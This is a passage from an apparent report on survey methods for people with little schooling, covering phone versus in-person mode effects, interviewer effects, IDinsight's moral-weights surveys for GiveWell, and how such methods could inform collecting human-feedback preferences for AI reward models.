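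The share of people who changed their answer rose steeply with the number of options. Some of that rise is expected by chance, because two random picks from k equally likely options match with probability 1/k. They therefore differ 50% of the time with two options and 90% of the time with ten. The last column below shows agreement above chance as a share of its maximum possible value.

| Options | Question | Gave different answers | Expected from random answers | Agreement above chance |
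|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes-or-no questions | 36% | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | Control over one's life | 58% | 67% | 13% |
| 4 | Adequacy of income | 65% | 75% | 13% |
| 5 | Harm from extreme weather | 71% | 80% | 11% |
| 10 | Well-being ladder | 82% | 90% | 9% |

Even these low figures can make the questions look more reliable than they are, because answers match by chance more often when most people choose the same option. About 83% of people reported a recent shock, such as a flood or a theft, when asked in person, and 97% did when asked by phone. Two unrelated sets of answers with those shares would agree 82% of the time.

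Exact agreement is too strict a test for the ladder, however. The two answers were within one step in 43% of cases, compared with 28% for random answers, and three or more steps apart in a third of cases, compared with 56%. The ladder therefore carried more information than its 82% suggests. The table also does not show that a long scale is worse than a short one for the same question, because the topic changed along with the number of options and the experiment did not include a ladder with three steps.

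Some of this inconsistency would have appeared without any change of mode, but the Nigerian team could not measure how much because it did not interview anyone twice in the same mode. *Building the Evidence Base for Remote Data Collection* (Greenleaf, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) describes a World Bank study in Honduras that repeated questions within ten weeks. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, reliability was 0.77 in person, 0.74 by text message and 0.86 by recorded voice. Recorded voice was the most consistent mode, but its results differed most from the others, so consistent answers can still be wrong. The same review covers a Lebanese survey in which 95.6% of people gave the same answer in person and by phone about whether they smoked. Answers to a plain question about a daily habit can evidently change less between modes than answers to a question about who controls one's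 life.

More educated respondents were slightly more consistent. Compared with Nigerian respondents who had not completed primary school, those with primary education were 4 percentage points less likely to give two different answers, those with secondary education about 5 and those with tertiary education about 7. The median respondent changed 56% of their answers, so even well-educated people were often inconsistent. Sex, age and speaking the interview language at home made no detectable difference. If researchers estimate a correction for survey mode among schooled people, it may still fit unschooled people poorly.

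### The gap between phone owners and non-owners

Because the team gave everyone a phone, it could also compare households that had already owned one with households that had not. These groups differed significantly on about half of the outcomes, and where they did, the gap was usually 21% to 80% as large as the mode effect. Phone owners placed themselves higher on the well-being ladder, while answering by phone moved people down it. In an ordinary phone survey, which reaches only people who own phones, these two errors could partly cancel and leave the average nearly right.

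The comparison overstates coverage error, because only some households lack a phone. Markhof, Castaing and colleagues (2025), in slides also titled *The effect of survey mode on data quality*, report that phone owners were 0.38 steps higher on the ladder than non-owners. If a quarter of households had no phone, surveying only owners would raise the average by less than 0.1 steps, compared with a mode effect of almost 0.8 steps. However, ordinary phone surveys lose more people than the experiment did for reasons other than phone ownership. Only 8% of people in the experiment failed to complete the phone interview, compared with 35% in the World Bank's regular phone survey in Nigeria.

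The slides also report how much phone owners and non-owners differ in attitude, which the comparisons of phone and web samples do not. On the statements about control, the two groups differed by at most 0.07 points on the three-point scale, while the mode effects were 0.18 to 0.67 points. This is mildly reassuring about the people phone surveys miss. But answers that agree so little from one week to the next are very noisy, which makes real differences between groups hard to detect.

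### What the Nigerian results leave open

The experiment cannot show which mode was closer to the truth, because the formula gives only the difference between the two modes' errors. Castaing and colleagues had no bank records, clinic files or other outside measure that would reveal either error by itself. The experiment also had no deliberately reversed questions for detecting acquiescence, and the three statements about control are only a rough substitute.

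The phone and in-person interviews differed in more than the channel. They had different interviewers, and the in-person questions were part of a much longer survey that took 238 minutes on average, although most of the questions analysed came early in it. People who finished the phone interview received 1,500 naira of airtime, while households interviewed in person received a food flask worth 6,150 naira. The households also had experience with phone interviews, having been through four earlier rounds, according to Markhof and colleagues' slides.

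Interview length could affect some results. In a four-hour interview, people may learn that saying yes to a question about a business or a medical bill leads to more questions, and start saying no. The in-person figures would then be too low, and the phone figures more accurate. This explanation is less convincing for the statements about control, where agreeing doesn't obviously lead to more questions.

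In a World Bank review, Huryol (2025) reran the code for *The effect of survey mode on data quality* and reproduced every main result. Markhof and colleagues plan a panel of 1,500 households in Bangladesh that would assign interviewers at random, record the conversations and check some answers against benchmarks. The panel could distinguish between several explanations that can't be told apart in the Nigerian data.

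### Live calls, recorded voice and text messages

A developer who surveys people by phone still has to choose a method. *In Search of the Optimal Mode for Mobile Phone Surveys* (Lau, Cronberg and colleagues, 2019) compared live interviews conducted in Nigeria in 2016 with recorded-voice and text-message surveys conducted there in 2017. All three used random phone numbers, and the results were benchmarked against a large in-person household survey from 2013. The recorded-voice and text surveys included the same 12 questions, one of which was about voting in the 2015 presidential election, when official turnout was 32% of voting-age adults.

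| Measure | In person | Live call | Recorded voice | Text message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 99% | 15% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Women | 53% | 33% | 28% | 36% |
| No schooling | 39% | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Post-secondary education | 13% | 40% | 50% | 51% |
| Living in a village | 57% | 19% | 24% | 21% |
| Said they voted, unweighted | No data | No data | 68% | 59% |
| Said they voted, weighted | No data | No data | 72% | 60% |
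| Cost of 3,000 completed surveys, live call = 100 | No data | 100 | 43 | 24 |

Recorded-voice surveys, which are meant to help people who can't read, reached more people without schooling than text-message surveys did. But 81% of those who completed the voice survey said they could read very well, compared with 85% for the text survey. Voice did not bring in many non-readers, perhaps because they still had to pick up a call from an unknown number, trust a recording and answer with the keypad. Text messages did best at reaching women. Lau and colleagues suggest that some women who avoid calls from strangers will open a message because they can see what it is about.

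The text platform could show only two languages at a time, English and one other, and 94% of its respondents chose English. The other methods offered four languages, and 60% of people answering the recorded voice chose English. Lau and colleagues repeated their comparison among English users only and found the same pattern, so language choice does not explain most of the pattern.

Weighting by age, sex, education and village residence failed to correct the voting figures. The estimate from text messages barely moved, and the one from recorded voice got worse. Weighting also reduced precision, so that 1,818 recorded-voice interviews gave only about as much precision as 590 equally weighted ones. People who answer a survey from a stranger may be more civic-minded than others of the same age and schooling, and some may claim to have voted when they did not. The study cannot separate these two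 sources of error. The first is the greater worry for chatbot feedback, because people who are willing to help a stranger could easily hold particular views about how an assistant should behave.

Recorded voice looks better when the costs of reaching people without schooling are compared. For each such person, it cost about two-thirds as much as text messages and about a quarter as much as live calls, going by the shares in the table. Live calls cost more partly because the interviews had 86 questions. Live interviewers are also still more realistic for tasks that need explanation. Lau and colleagues note that researchers rarely use recorded or text surveys for more than 20 or 30 questions.

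### Answers meant to please

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. Innovations for Poverty Action's *What does the evidence say about mode effects on data quality?* gathers conflicting results from poorer countries on whether phone interviews reduce this bias. They might do so because the interviewer can't see the respondent's face.

In Burkina Faso, 40% of women in a phone survey said they used contraception, against 26% in an in-person survey of different women. In Kenya, the same mothers and carers described infants' diets 12 to 18 points more favourably by phone than in person. If these are the answers that make respondents look good, interviewing by phone increased the bias towards them. In Lebanon, fewer people said by phone that they exercised regularly (39%, against 46% in person), and more men said they drank alcohol (58%, against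 54%), which suggests that people were franker by phone. A study in Honduras found very little difference between the two methods.

Innovations for Poverty Action suggests that women with little experience of phones may be suspicious of a call and therefore more guarded, but none of the studies tested this. Acquiescence could also explain the results in Burkina Faso, where the flattering answer was probably also "yes". It explains the Lebanese results less well, because people there said yes less often about exercise and more often about alcohol when interviewed by phone. Nearly all of this evidence concerns health behaviour. A person who exaggerates how well a baby eats may have no reason to misstate an opinion about a chatbot's tone, but might well do so about its advice on marriage or religion.

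### Private answers from people who cannot read

An audio self-interview lets someone answer privately without reading. The respondent listens to recorded questions through headphones and taps an answer on a device. Young Lives (2025), a long-running study of young people, introduced the method in India and Ethiopia for questions on violence, sexual health and sensitive attitudes. Respondents heard a speaker of their own sex and answered by tapping coloured shapes, so someone nearby would not hear the question and would see only a tap on a shape.

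The clearest evidence on attitudes comes from a related method in Benin. In *Measuring Norms and Enumerator Effects*, Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux (2024) compared 526 women who answered on private tablets in group sessions with 321 who had ordinary face-to-face interviews. The women in the group sessions sat apart from one another while an interviewer read each question and its options aloud several times. Each question had a number and a colour so the interviewer could check that everyone was on the right one, and pictograms stood for the answers.

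Answers about women's roles changed greatly. Face to face, 61% said housework is a woman's job, compared with 87% on the tablets. The share who thought a wife's own business slows her husband's farming was 9% face to face and 47% on the tablets. The share who said they alone decide how to spend their own money fell from 58% face to face to 22% on the tablets. Answers to most factual questions changed little. Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux conclude that women facing an educated, mostly urban interviewer gave the more egalitarian answers they thought the interviewer wanted.

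Confusion with the tablets is unlikely to explain these differences. If many women had tapped at random, rare answers would have become more common on both the farming and pineapple questions, and by similar amounts. But the share of women who said their mother had grown pineapples rose only from 9% face to face to 14% on the tablets, while the figure for the question about farming rose from 9% to 47%. Random tapping would also have moved the housework answers toward an even split, and they moved away from one.

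Other weaknesses remain. In the tablet group, 21.8% of women dropped out, compared with 4.4% in the other group, though the remaining women in the two groups had similar characteristics. The tablet group was also due to receive business training and a subsidy. It answered at its first training session, before the training began, but knowing that help was coming could have affected some answers. Finally, no interviewer worked on both methods, so any question with a large gap between methods will also show a large interviewer effect. This undermines one part of the argument, which is that answers changed most on questions where the interviewer's identity explained much of the variation.

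Audio self-interviews have had mixed results in studies of violence and sexual behaviour. In *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal*, Peterman, Dione and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 3,400 women and girls to an audio self-interview or a face-to-face one. Reports of violence by a partner were 4 to 7 points higher with audio, according to Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux. The results were less consistent in a randomised study of unmarried young women in Malawi, summarised by the Guttmacher Institute. With audio, fewer women reported ever having had sex (35%, against 48% face to face), but more reported several partners (27% against 17%), and their answers contradicted each other more often. Greater privacy alone is unlikely to explain the contradictions. Some women may have misunderstood the questions or pressed the wrong key, with no interviewer there to notice.

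### Who is asking

Familiarity with the interviewer can have some of the same effect as privacy. Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026), in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, sampled 1,067 small-business owners in Kampala, Uganda, who had all taken part in an earlier survey. They randomly assigned each owner to a familiar or new interviewer and, separately, to a phone or in-person interview, and completed 836 interviews.

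People with a familiar interviewer gave answers that followed prevailing norms less closely, by 0.15 standard deviations on an index of sensitive attitudes. For instance, refugees with a familiar interviewer were 27 percentage points less likely to say they felt connected with Uganda, although only about one respondent in eight was a refugee. The evidence for the overall difference is moderate, with a p-value of 0.09 after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Baseler and colleagues interpret the difference as greater honesty, which assumes that people who misreport lean toward the accepted view. That assumption is reasonable here because the government and aid organisations publicly held that view too.

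In Kampala, interviewing people by phone rather than in person made almost no difference to their answers on sensitive attitudes. The effects in Nigeria were large, but the Kampala respondents were city traders who were used to phones and had met the survey team before, and their questionnaire was short. The Nigerian effects may depend on schooling, long interviews or the wording of particular questions. One Kampala result weakly resembled those from Nigeria. Respondents agreed somewhat more often by phone that people can be trusted and are helpful, though the evidence for this difference was weak after correction for multiple tests.

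Adida, Ferree and colleagues (2016), in *Who's asking?*, found in surveys from 14 African countries that people also answer differently when the interviewer belongs to their own ethnic group. The differences were largest between groups with a history of political competition and conflict, and where either the interviewer or the respondent shared the head of state's ethnicity. Sharing the respondent's ethnicity does not make an interviewer neutral, since respondents may feel freer to criticise outsiders or feel more pressure to show loyalty. Where an experiment is possible, randomly assigning interviewers within each area would at least show how large the effect is.

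Baseler and colleagues also describe an earlier Ugandan experiment, by Di Maio and Fiala, that did assign interviewers at random. The interviewer had little effect on answers to most demographic questions, but urban interviewers changed rural people's answers on the most sensitive political topics by 0.40 to 0.55 standard deviations. A company that sends staff from the capital to ask villagers about a chatbot's political answers could affect the villagers' responses in a similar way.

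A larger sample does not solve the problem if a few interviewers collect it. Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026) used repeat checks from nine large household surveys and found strong differences between interviewers, both in person and by phone. Suppose each interviewer questions m people, and differences between interviewers account for a share ρ of the variation in answers. The variance of the average is then larger than with independent answers by a factor of

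1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten interviewers, 100 respondents each and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so 1,000 answers are about as informative as 168 independent ones. Fifty interviewers with 20 respondents each would reduce the factor to 1.95. Hiring and training more interviewers, each doing fewer interviews, can therefore be more useful than adding respondents.

### Agree/disagree items and long scales

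Reversing a statement helps measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with anything. Suppose a fifth of people agree with anything, and 40% of the others think a chatbot should tell people to consult their family before a big decision. Then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52% will agree with that statement. If a comparable group hears the opposite statement, 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68% will agree with it. The two figures add up to 120%, and the excess over 100% is the share who agree with anything. Excluding them gives the correct figure for everyone else, (52 − 20)/80 = 40%. The opinions of the people who always agree remain unknown, and they may be the people with the least schooling.

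A better solution is usually to describe both positions instead of asking for agreement with one, so that there is no statement to go along with. For example, respondents can be told that some people want the chatbot to suggest asking the family and others want it to leave the decision to the person, then asked which is closer to their own view. Listeners may still favour whichever position they heard last, so the order should vary at random. Choosing between two chatbot answers, as raters commonly do in human feedback, has the same advantage over judging whether a single answer is "helpful".

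The case against long scales is weaker than the 82% figure suggests, because no experiment here varied the number of options for one question. The stronger objection is that people chose the ends of the ladder much more often by phone than in person. Comparing a phone survey with an in-person one would therefore make the phone respondents seem more divided, even though they were the same people. It may help to split the question in two, first asking which side someone is on and then whether they feel that way a little or a lot. Each step has only two options to remember, and the result is still a four-point scale. Projects should pilot this format with unschooled respondents before relying on it, since the Nigerian results show only that the usual format works badly.

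When researchers have to combine modes, they can estimate the average mode effect by asking some of the same people the same questions both ways. Subtracting that average may correct a national percentage, but not the individual choices that train a reward model, because answers shift in both directions and nobody knows whose did. For the invented country, a simpler remedy is to interview 200 randomly chosen online adults in person alongside the 300 offline ones, using the same interviewers. The national estimate from those 500 interviews alone would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and differences between the two groups would no longer be due to one using a web form and the other speaking to a visitor.

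## Field studies of values among people with little schooling

Using the same interviewers and questionnaire for everyone removes differences between survey modes, but the questions may still involve tasks that unschooled people have rarely done, such as rating an abstract principle or comparing two small risks. Several research teams have worked on this problem in villages and poor city neighbourhoods. One of the best-documented cases comes from charity evaluation.

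GiveWell, a US nonprofit that recommends charities, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes. It does this with moral weights, which are numbers for how much good each outcome does compared with doubling one person's consumption for a year. In August 2019 its staff's median weights were 48 for preventing the death of a child under five and 85 for anyone older. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains that very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries about such trade-offs. GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, the research organisation behind the phone surveys in rural India, to question people similar to those its charities serve. Part of the method, as in human feedback for AI, was to turn people's choices between pairs of options into scores.

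### Methods that failed in the pilots

In 2018 IDinsight ran four pilots in Kwale County, Kenya, with 166, 71, 34 and 152 people, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports that the organization tried more than 15 approaches to measuring preferences in all. In the first pilot, about half of the respondents could not read Kiswahili and a third had never been to school.

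IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences Pilot* (2018) describes several methods that the team dropped, including an auction for bed nets, which protect against malaria. Respondents named the sum of cash that would be as good to them as a net, and a random draw then decided whether they received the net or money. Under these rules, an honest answer is the best strategy. IDinsight hoped to use the sum to infer how much people valued the lives that nets save. Most people named roughly the market price, which was probably an honest answer but didn't show how much they valued those lives.

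The team first described diseases that killed 1%, 50% or 100% of those who caught them, but respondents also struggled with small risks, so the team soon kept only the 100% version. Group exercises in dividing up a budget failed because people in a group tended to spread the money very evenly, according to a talk on the project by Alice Redfern, a manager at IDinsight.

### What respondents understood

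*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports on a main survey of 1,820 adults from poor households, conducted in 2019 in two counties of Kenya and two districts of Ghana. Overall, 43% had not completed primary school. The share who could read and write was 68% in Kenya and 19% in Ghana.

In the first part, interviewers asked what people would pay for a medicine that lowered their risk of dying. They first trained people to compare risks, using two lotteries, then two dangerous roads, then two people with different chances of dying in the next ten years. They showed each risk as coloured figures on a grid of 1,000. After a wrong answer, the interviewer read out a scripted explanation and asked again. A printed card with a list of prices had not worked for people who could not read, so interviewers used it only as a prop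 and accepted any sum people named.

People did well when both risks were out of 1,000: 81% correctly said at the first attempt that 10 in 1,000 was riskier than 5 in 1,000. But when the choice was between 1 in 100 and 2 in 1,000, only 34% knew which was riskier, according to GiveWell. (Redfern and colleagues give 84% in an appendix, but their text describes poor understanding of such differences, which fits the lower figure.) Guessing at random would have given about 50%, so many people must have chosen 2 in 1,000 because 2 is larger than 1, a mistake that is also common among educated people. After up to two explanations, 92% had the right answer. This is weak evidence of learning, because someone who is told that one of two answers is wrong can give the other.

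Respondents then heard about a disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years. They were willing to pay $393 on average, adjusted for local prices, for a medicine that cut the risk by 5 in 1,000. If 200 people each bought it, one fewer would be expected to die, so the implied value of a life is 200 × $393, or about $79,000. This calculation works only if people would pay twice as much for twice the protection. Respondents also priced a stronger medicine that cut the risk by 10 in 1,000, and they came close to this, offering 1.9 times as much for it. But half of them heard about the stronger medicine first, and their first offers were only 1.5 times as high as those of people who heard about the weaker one first. Much of the apparent consistency therefore came from people adjusting their second answer to fit their first. In an earlier pilot, people offered only about twice as much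 for 30 times the protection.

These estimates include only the 63% of respondents who passed four comprehension checks. The pass rate was 72% in Ghana and 54% in Kenya, the reverse of what literacy rates would suggest. Translation, interviewers or local experience may have mattered more than reading ability. The exclusions also changed the result, since the implied value for the full sample was about $100,000. A comprehension check can thus cause a problem similar to coverage error, by removing people whose answers differ from those of the people who remain. Researchers who use such checks should report results with and without the people who fail.

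### Lives against cash

The second part avoided asking about small risks by having people decide for their community. In IDinsight's wording, one programme saved six young children and gave $1,000 each to five extremely poor families. The other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to a larger number of families. Picture cards showed both programmes. Each respondent made three choices, with the larger number of families drawn at random between 15 and 105. If someone always chose the programme that saved the extra child, the interviewer raised the number to 1,000 and then to 10,000.

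Respondents faced two comprehension checks. One pair included a programme that was plainly better, and another pair appeared twice to see whether people would make the same choice again. Eighty-eight percent of respondents passed both checks. Someone answering at random would pass both a quarter of the time, so this rate is consistent with up to about 15% of respondents guessing.

Overall, 54% of respondents switched to the cash programme once enough families would benefit, half of them at 30 transfers or fewer. Another 8% always chose cash, and 38% chose the extra child even against 10,000 transfers, worth $10 million. This last group made up 24% of respondents in Kenya and 52% in Ghana.

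To turn the choices into a single value, Redfern and colleagues used a logit model. If one programme saves L more lives than the other and makes C more transfers, the chance that a respondent chooses it is

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β₁L + β₂C))]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, with each option's score equal to β₁ times its lives plus β₂ times its transfers. The ratio β₁/β₂ is the number of transfers worth one life. The estimate was 91, with a standard error of 44, giving a range of roughly 5 to 178. The estimate for Ghana alone was 201, but its standard error of 1,352 makes it almost uninformative.

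The model fails because someone who never accepts cash has a β₂ of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. The formula also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so it blends those people with the 54% who do trade. In a similar experiment on saving people of different ages, the same kind of model gave people over 40 a negative value, as if their deaths were a benefit. No respondent in the qualitative interviews argued this, but many had chosen the younger group every time.

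A median works better. In the two countries together, 62% of people switched at some number of transfers, so the median is finite, somewhere above 30 transfers. In Ghana, more than half never switched, so the median is above the highest offer. A reward model fitted to choices between chatbot answers could have the same problem if many raters follow a fixed rule, such as rejecting any answer that insults a religion, however useful the rest is.

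### How GiveWell used the answers

IDinsight converted the survey's values into GiveWell's units by dividing them by $286, the estimated yearly consumption of a typical cash recipient. GiveWell had not yet vetted that step when it published the results. The table shows the survey results beside the weights GiveWell used before and afterwards.

| Weights | Death of a child under five | Death of an older person |
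|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, price of reducing a risk | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices for the community | 318 | 167 |
| Adopted in November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

The weights GiveWell adopted moved towards the respondents' views but did not match them. GiveWell attributed the direction of the change to both the survey and independent arguments for giving health more weight, and it expected no major effect on its funding that year. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a larger influence, in which the survey pushed GiveWell to give more money to health charities.

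A year later GiveWell wanted separate weights for narrower age groups. GiveWell (2020) concluded that the survey did not give a coherent and accurate picture of people's preferences. The questions were very hard, and the results by single year of age were erratic, with children of seven and eight valued far more highly than those of six or nine. GiveWell instead surveyed about 70 of its largest donors. Their answers made up 60% of the new age weights, a staff member's earlier weights 10%, and expected years of life lost the other 30%, partly as a stand-in for the African survey.

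Donors were quick to reach and could answer detailed questions, but GiveWell (2025) acknowledges that they knew little about the lives of the people affected and were not diverse. The survey still supports the basic ratio, in which preventing a death is worth about 100 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. A developer who collects rough answers from villagers and detailed ones from web users will face similar pressure to let the web users settle the details.

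### The 2025 pilots

In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight to find out whether better methods would produce clearer answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, followed by larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India. To check understanding, interviewers asked people to explain the question in their own words and rate how certain they were. To make answers more realistic, they read out a script about how hypothetical choices can differ from real ones and gave people time to think.

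The team also tried rewarding truthful answers. In one method, the Bayesian truth serum, people earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. In another, inferred valuation, people say what others would choose.

None of this made preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample said that no number of cash transfers would make them give up saving one more child, much the same as six years earlier. The samples were probably small. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* gives a planned sample of 100 people in each country, which would put the margin of error for the Kenyan figure at about 8 percentage points either way. The pilots could have missed a modest improvement, but probably not a large one.

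IDinsight also asked about benefits other than saving a child's life. Many people still refused to name any number of transfers that would outweigh reducing anaemia in children, and nearly everyone refused when the choice involved a young woman's access to family planning.

### Two readings of a refusal

A refusal may express a firm moral view. Many respondents in 2019 argued that no amount of money can match the value of a life, sometimes citing their religion. Others said that any child might grow up to lead or support the whole community. If so, the respondent understood the choice and answered it, and an analyst who drops the answer discards an opinion because it does not fit the model.

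Alternatively, the person may have misunderstood the question or rejected its terms. Redfern and colleagues found that some people refused because they doubted that the cash would reach families or be well spent, although the question had asked them to take the delivery of the money for granted. It would be a serious mistake to treat such a refusal as valuing a life at over $10 million.

The comprehension checks cannot distinguish the two, because anyone who follows the rule "save the most children" will pass both without considering the cash. The first Kenyan pilot offers better evidence. Respondents chose between a medicine that would save one person and $1,000 for each of a growing number of households. Even against 10,000 households, 68% chose the medicine when the patient was one year old, 54% when the patient was 30 and 23% when the patient was 60. Someone who rejects the exercise,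 or who believes that no life may be weighed against money, should refuse the cash whatever the patient's age. At most 23% of respondents can have done that. The other refusals for the one-year-old, about two-thirds of the total, depended on the patient's age.

The wording also mattered a great deal. In that direct form, 68% refused for a one-year-old, compared with 24% of Kenyans in the 2019 survey, where both programmes saved some children and gave some cash. The pilot sample was almost entirely mothers of young children, which may explain part of the gap. People in the pilot also imagined being the village chairman and set a budget to cure a one-year-old, with a median of $1,000. Some people must have both set a budget of $1,000 or less and refused $10 million in transfers, though the budget may reflect what they thought a village could borrow. The refusals over anaemia, which seldom kills,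 also suggest that people had reasons besides the sanctity of life.

Further tests could separate the readings more cleanly.

| Test | A firm moral view | A misunderstood or rejected question |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question some weeks later | The same refusal, for the same reason | Answers that often change |
| Ask the person to retell the choice | An accurate account, including the cash | An account that omits the cash or saves everyone |
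| Save equal numbers of children and vary the cash | A preference for more cash | Indifference to the cash, or another refusal |
| Replace cash with something people trust, such as a new well | Still a refusal | Often a trade, if distrust of cash was the reason |

A third possibility is that people refuse because choosing money over a child looks callous in front of an interviewer. Researchers could test this by having people answer privately, on tablets like those used in Benin.

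In human feedback data, a firm view is best stored as a rule that limits what a model may do, while a rejected question is a missing answer. A form that allows only "first" or "second" records both as ordinary preferences. Adding a "neither" option and asking for a reason would keep them distinct and add a few seconds per question.

### Portraits in place of abstract values

Survey researchers ran into a related problem when they asked people to rate values directly. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic values, including security, tradition and self-direction (choosing for oneself). His theory arranges these values in a circle. People who prize one value should tend to prize its neighbours and care less about the values opposite it.

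Schwartz first tested this theory with a list of more than 50 terms, such as "social justice" and "inner harmony". Respondents rated each one as a guiding principle in their lives on a nine-point scale. The predicted circle of values appeared in most countries but not in several samples from sub-Saharan Africa, India, Malaysia and rural areas of poorer countries. Either the theory did not hold there or people could not do the rating task.

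Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values with a Different Method of Measurement*, replaced abstract value terms with 29 short portraits of people that never name the value they measure. One describes a person who likes thinking up new ideas and doing things in an original way. The respondent chooses from six answers to say how much like them this person is. Respondents don't have to define "creativity" or think about guiding principles, and comparing oneself with another person is an everyday habit.

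With the portraits, the expected circle appeared among 3,210 people in a representative South African sample and 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, as well as in Italy. This suggests that the old questionnaire caused at least some of the earlier failures, but it is not conclusive because the team did not randomly assign Africans to portraits or abstract ratings. Only 200 Israeli students completed both questionnaires. The Ugandan result shows that portraits work for young people, but does not establish that they work for adults who never went to school. Because the circle comes from correlations across many people, it can appear clearly even when each person's scores are noisy.

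### What people new to surveys find hard

The portraits kept a six-point answer scale, and scales are themselves difficult. *Survey Practice in Non-Survey-Literate Populations* (Massey, 2025) reports on 80 cognitive interviews, in which respondents answered survey questions and then explained how they understood them. The interviews took place in Rio de Janeiro, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, and most of the respondents were mothers with very little education. The questions, written for UNICEF, were about schooling for children with disabilities.

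Many interviewees did not know what the interviewer wanted from them. Some hoped for a job or a better school place, and others worried about giving the wrong answer even when asked for an opinion. Terms such as "academic skills" confused people who dealt with schools every week. Simpler synonyms often did not help, because the idea was as unfamiliar as the word. One mother hesitated to say that her child was in a special classroom because the school called it the resource room.

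The scale ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One respondent objected that a person either agrees or does not, and another chose "strongly agree" and then wanted to add "disagree". A third grew so tired that she agreed with everything, which would look like acquiescence in the data. One interviewer noticed that a respondent had given the opposite of her real opinion without realising it. The survey's designers had adopted this scale because people in earlier tests found yes-or-no answers too blunt, so a format that one group prefers may not work for another.

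Massey found these problems throughout the questionnaire, but they were worse for abstract opinions than for facts about people's own lives. The study shows how answers go wrong but cannot show how often, because it had no random sample and no comparison group with more schooling. Massey recommends having community members explain the survey beforehand, keeping the answer options the same throughout and asking about direct experience. *Challenges Conducting Cognitive Interviews in Low and Middle Income Countries*, which draws on work with older adults in Lebanon, points out that cognitive interviews are themselves an unfamiliar task. Someone embarrassed by a question may also be embarrassed to admit they did not understand it.

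### Beans and stones

*Measuring Subjective Expectations in Developing Countries* (Delavande, Giné and McKenzie, 2011) reviews surveys in which people used objects instead of a numerical scale to show how likely they thought an event was. The interviewer hands over ten beans or stones, explains that each stands for one chance in ten, and asks the respondent to put some on a plate. An empty plate means the event will certainly not happen, and ten beans mean it certainly will. To describe a range of outcomes, such as next season's harvest, the respondent divides the beans among squares on a sheet of paper, each representing a different amount.

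To check that people understood the method, interviewers in Malawi asked them how likely they were to go to the market within two days, and then within two weeks. The second answer should never be lower than the first, and very few people gave a lower one. Delavande and colleagues conclude that people with little schooling can generally answer such questions, and that their answers help predict what they later do. In an experiment in India, the same researchers found that changing the number of beans or the order of the questions made little difference, though using more beans gave somewhat more accurate answers.

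Beans would not have solved IDinsight's problem with small risks. Ten beans cannot show a chance between zero and 10%, and showing a risk of 5 in 1,000 would take at least 200. Beans are better suited to moderate chances and to strength of preference. A respondent could divide ten beans between two chatbot answers, giving seven to the better one and three to the other. The interviewer would have to explain that the beans now show how much better an answer is, since someone who has just used them to show chances might divide them by how likely each answer is to be true.

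### A question about AI as a story

A web survey might ask people how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that "an AI assistant should respect users' autonomy when giving advice". A respondent in Rio would probably have trouble with the assistant, the autonomy and the scale. An interviewer could tell a short story instead:

> Amina has a chance of work in the city. She asks the helper on her phone whether to go. One kind of helper describes the pay, the cost of a room and the journey, and leaves the choice to her. Another kind describes the same things and tells her to talk with her family before she chooses. Which kind would you want for someone like you?

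The story takes less than half a minute to read aloud. Before accepting an answer, the interviewer asks the respondent to retell how the two helpers differ. The respondent then points to one of two pictures, or says "neither" and explains why. Someone who has never heard of AI can answer from experience of giving and receiving advice, and isn't asked to agree with a statement. Interviewers could also play both pieces of advice as recordings, which would produce paired choices of the kind used to train reward models, something a rating of autonomy can't provide.

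The drawback is that answers now depend on who the story is about. Suppose 75% of people choose the helper that sends Amina to her family, but only 45% do when the story is about a young man called Musa. A survey that used only one story would present its figure as a view about AI, when it was partly a view about women leaving home. Telling each story to a random half of the sample would reveal the difference, which the abstract question would have hidden. But if the survey also varied the decision, for example between work and an operation, 500 interviews would leave only 125 for each of the four versions, with a margin of error of about 9 points instead of the full sample's 4.

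Even four stories do not establish a general principle, so a developer would still have to guess what the same people would want when someone asks about a loan or a divorce. Whoever writes the stories also decides which considerations respondents hear, and calling the software a "helper" may lead people to imagine a person with good intentions. The results also cannot be compared directly with existing surveys that used the abstract wording. Researchers could measure part of the difference between the two forms by giving both, in random order, to people with enough schooling to answer either. If even these people's story answers do not match their ratings, the two forms measure different things, and the story results need their own reference distribution.

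## Tests of whether translated questions measure the same thing

The story about Amina calls the software on her phone a "helper". A translator may have to choose between a word that suggests a servant and one that suggests an adviser, and people could easily want different things from a servant than from an adviser. If villagers in one country prefer the helper that sends Amina to her family and villagers in another don't, the two groups may hold different values or may have heard different questions. Survey researchers try to prevent differences in the questions through careful translation, then look for signs of them in the answers.

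### Translating a questionnaire

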